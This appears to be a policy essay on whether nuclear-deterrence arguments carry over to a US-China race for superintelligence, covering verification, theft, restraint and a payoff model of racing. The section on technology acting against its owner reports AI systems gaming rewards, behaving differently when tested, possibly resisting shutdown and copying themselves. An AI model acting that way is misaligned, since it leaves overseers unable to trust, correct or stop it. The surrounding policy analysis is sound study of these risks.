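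*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country that had it would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, military strength or influence, and it might not always succeed. The study lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political after-effects. The first country to get AGI could lose power through some of these as easily as gain it.

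*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that several limits on turning military strength into political results would remain even with "wonder-weapons". Iran is a current example. The United States has far better weapons, but two rounds of bombing have not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites.

CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, so the study cannot rule out dominance through AI. It does show that Aschenbrenner needs a further argument that better AI would give one country control over others. His Gulf War example is not enough, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

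### A promise that nobody could enforce

A country with a large lead in AI could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use it against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They think a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, but that fear of one could still provoke a preventive attack.

Governments often show good intentions by making sacrifices. Patell and Guest explain why this works badly with powerful AI. A government that planned to crush its rivals would gain even more from reassuring them than a peaceful government would, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices. Concern for its reputation would not restrain it much either if nobody could punish it once it had the advantage. The people in charge might also change, or change their minds, which is what Theodore Hall feared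 about an American monopoly on the bomb.

One of the more inventive proposals is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promises. But AI might make the United States rich enough not to miss the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, which is a good reason to start offering it early. The nuclear balance is much easier to live with by comparison, because two states with second-strike capability can each punish a broken promise and so need far less trust.

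### Whether anyone can count it

American and Soviet officials could count each other's missiles and bombers, and they roughly agreed on what the totals meant. No comparable count exists for AI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that countries are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Two governments could then go to war because each expected to win. One of them might not know that the other had broken into its computer systems.

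AI inspections would be harder to accept than nuclear ones, as well as harder to carry out. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's army. An inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to check compliance with a treaty could learn military and commercial secrets, because a bank, a spy agency and a drone force may all use the same kind of model.

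Vaynman and Volpe would therefore give up on limiting AI itself and try to keep its military uses visibly separate from civilian ones, for example by running them on different hardware. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets once looked much alike, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood in the open. However, armies wanted silos for their own reasons. An army gains nothing comparable by giving up the best commercial AI, so governments would have to impose the separation against their own interests.

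Miles Brundage, another contributor, is more optimistic about monitoring the largest systems. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could check whether a country can account for all its known computing power. This might catch a large secret training project, but inspectors would learn much less about what a finished model could do. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips may therefore help for some years, but not indefinitely.

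### Copying and theft

A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief with enough chips can start using a copy at once. A stolen warhead design still leaves a country with years of work to make the uranium or plutonium. Libya bought warhead designs from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network but never built a bomb.

CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Chinese planners presumably think similarly. If theft works, a lead is worth less than its length suggests, which weakens the case for racing to get one. It also weakens the argument for keeping AI in allied hands, because allied governments would be unable to stop rivals from stealing it.

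Copying AI is more dangerous when the thief is not a government. Fearon worries less about AGI overturning the nuclear balance than about individuals and small groups using it to make biological weapons. If anybody could do this, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Waltz's argument does not apply to them, because a threat to destroy cities would do little to deter people who have no cities to protect. Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing such attacks, much as the nuclear powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects the peaceful uses of AGI to make cooperation extremely difficult.

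### Uses in peacetime and at home

Governments build nuclear weapons hoping never to fire them, so limiting warheads costs the economy nothing. A limit on AI, by contrast, could slow medical research and lower profits. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that leaders feel less urgency about controlling information technologies, because the harms are vague and the uses are many.

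Companies, armies and spy agencies are gradually adopting AI for everyday use, which also makes it harder to draw the clear line MAIM needs for when a state should act against a rival's AI project.

Rendall and colleagues share Amodei's worry about misuse at home, and warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The case for allied nuclear weapons depends mostly on whether the allies will stay friendly with each other, but with AI, their citizens also have to consider whether their own governments might turn against them.

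### When the technology acts against its owner

Unlike nuclear weapons, which can explode by accident but have no aims, AI systems may acquire aims of their own. Developers train them partly by rewarding good results, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly broke rules to earn rewards, and to leading models that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims might resist being switched off, because that would stop it achieving almost anything.

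AI's failures so far have been limited, and nobody knows how well they predict what superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measured opinion, and the technology has changed a great deal since.

Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but are divided over whether its makers will be able to control it. If its makers cannot control it, deterrence offers little protection, because the system would have no cities to lose and might copy itself to other computers before anyone could attack it.

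### A catastrophe that both sides share

Tan works out how this danger affects a race between two countries. Let V be the value of superintelligence that does what its owner wants, p the chance that it does, D the damage to each country if it does not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of V that goes to the country that comes second. A country that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

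and a country that waits while its rival deploys can expect

SpV − (1 − p)D

The cost of catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines because uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both countries, whoever built it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S)pV − I

If this is above zero, a country does better by deploying, however large D is. With p at 0.5, V at 50, I at 1 and S at zero, the results are:

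| Damage from a catastrophe (D) | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −26 | −50 | 24 |
| 1,000 | −476 | −500 | 24 |

Deploying has a very poor expected payoff in both rows, but waiting is worse by the same amount in each. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back avoids the damage, so raising D from 100 to 1,000 would raise the gain needed to justify a first strike from 102 to 1,002.

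Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the first country to succeed would dominate the other in every field. That assumption makes the incentive to race strong, but Fearon and CNAS both give reasons to doubt it. A country that keeps its nuclear deterrent and copies the leader's model a year later gets much more than nothing. Still, a modest share would not stop the race, because in the example deploying first is the better choice until the second country's share reaches 48 per cent.

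Whether the shares could be that equal depends on the prize. A country that gets new medicines a year late still gets most of the benefit, but power over other countries is harder to share. Tan suggests an agreement to share the winnings, and Aschenbrenner would include one in his offer to China. On these figures, the split would have to be nearly equal. The winner would also have to honour it after winning, which is the problem that worries Patell and Guest.

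Tan also assumes that if one country waits, the other goes ahead. This matters at least as much as the size of the second prize. Let q be the chance that the rival goes ahead, and suppose that if neither country deploys, both keep what they have. With S at zero, waiting then costs

q × (1 − p)D

Waiting is now the better choice if q is below 52 per cent when D is 100, or below about 95 per cent when D is 1,000. A larger catastrophe does restrain the race in this version, because a country that waits has some chance of avoiding it. Tan cites a RAND paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, who also found that a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. He replies that they model countries deciding whether to start racing, while the present race has already begun.

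Governments have more reason to deploy first when each believes it is more careful than its rival. If each thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 40 per cent, the advantage of deploying first rises from 24 to 34 when D is 100, and to 124 when D is 1,000. Those who fear a catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by pointing to less trustworthy rivals, though they cannot all be the most careful.

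### The case against racing, and the reply

Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see little public evidence that China is trying to get there first, and they note that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

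Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid the race if that is still possible, for three reasons. First, it might lose, or spies might wipe out its lead. Second, the race might cause a war, for instance by raising tensions over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, or by encouraging governments to let AI make nuclear decisions. Third, the winner, whether or not it was a democracy, might lose control of its AI system.

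This is close to the argument against every new nuclear state, except that a nuclear exchange requires at least two nuclear states, while a country can lose control of superintelligence even if no other country has built it. A second builder adds to that danger. If two systems each had an independent 50 per cent chance of escaping control, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one escaped. The second system would add less risk if both countries used similar methods and tended to make the same mistakes.

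Supporters of an American lead can reply that restraint by one side helps only if it can trust or check the other. Tan's model supports this reply. An American president who thought China 80 per cent likely to go ahead would do better to deploy if D, the severity of a catastrophe, were 100, and to wait if it were 1,000. The decision then depends on guesses about Chinese intentions and about D, and nobody can measure either.

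Inspections would help with the first guess, but they would not always calm the rivalry. Tan expects a leader to slow down if inspectors can show that its rival is years behind. A country that is behind, however, may rush out an unsafe system if inspectors show that its rival is almost ready. Inspections would therefore be most useful early, while both countries still had a long way to go.

Some steps require less trust, such as sharing research on how to keep AI aligned. Rendall and colleagues propose doing this even with a competitor, because no government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Tan's model, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected damage from 50 to 10 when D is 100, whichever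 country deploys. But research that helps a government control its AI could also help it use that AI against its neighbours or its own people.

### What carries over

| Nuclear argument | Claim about nuclear weapons | How it fares with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safest in allied hands | Allies have little reason to attack each other | Survives, but does not protect their citizens from misuse at home |
| Safest in allied hands | Competent, friendly governments can look after the weapons | Weaker: thieves can copy a model, and the AI may not obey its owner |
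| Safest when rivals both have them | Fear of retaliation prevents attack | Probably survives between large nuclear powers, thanks to their nuclear weapons; it offers little against terrorists or uncontrolled AI |
| Safest when rivals both have them | A small force that can survive attack is enough | Survives for nuclear forces; a small AI programme may give no similar protection |
| Safest when rivals both have them | A worse catastrophe makes both sides more careful | Fails if each expects the other to go ahead; survives if each thinks the other may wait |
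| Every new holder adds danger | Accidents can happen to friends and rivals alike | Survives and becomes stronger, since one failure could harm everyone and even a single holder could cause it |
| Every new holder adds danger | Governments can slow the spread by controlling materials and inspecting sites | Partly survives: inspectors can track chips and data centres, but not every copy or better method |
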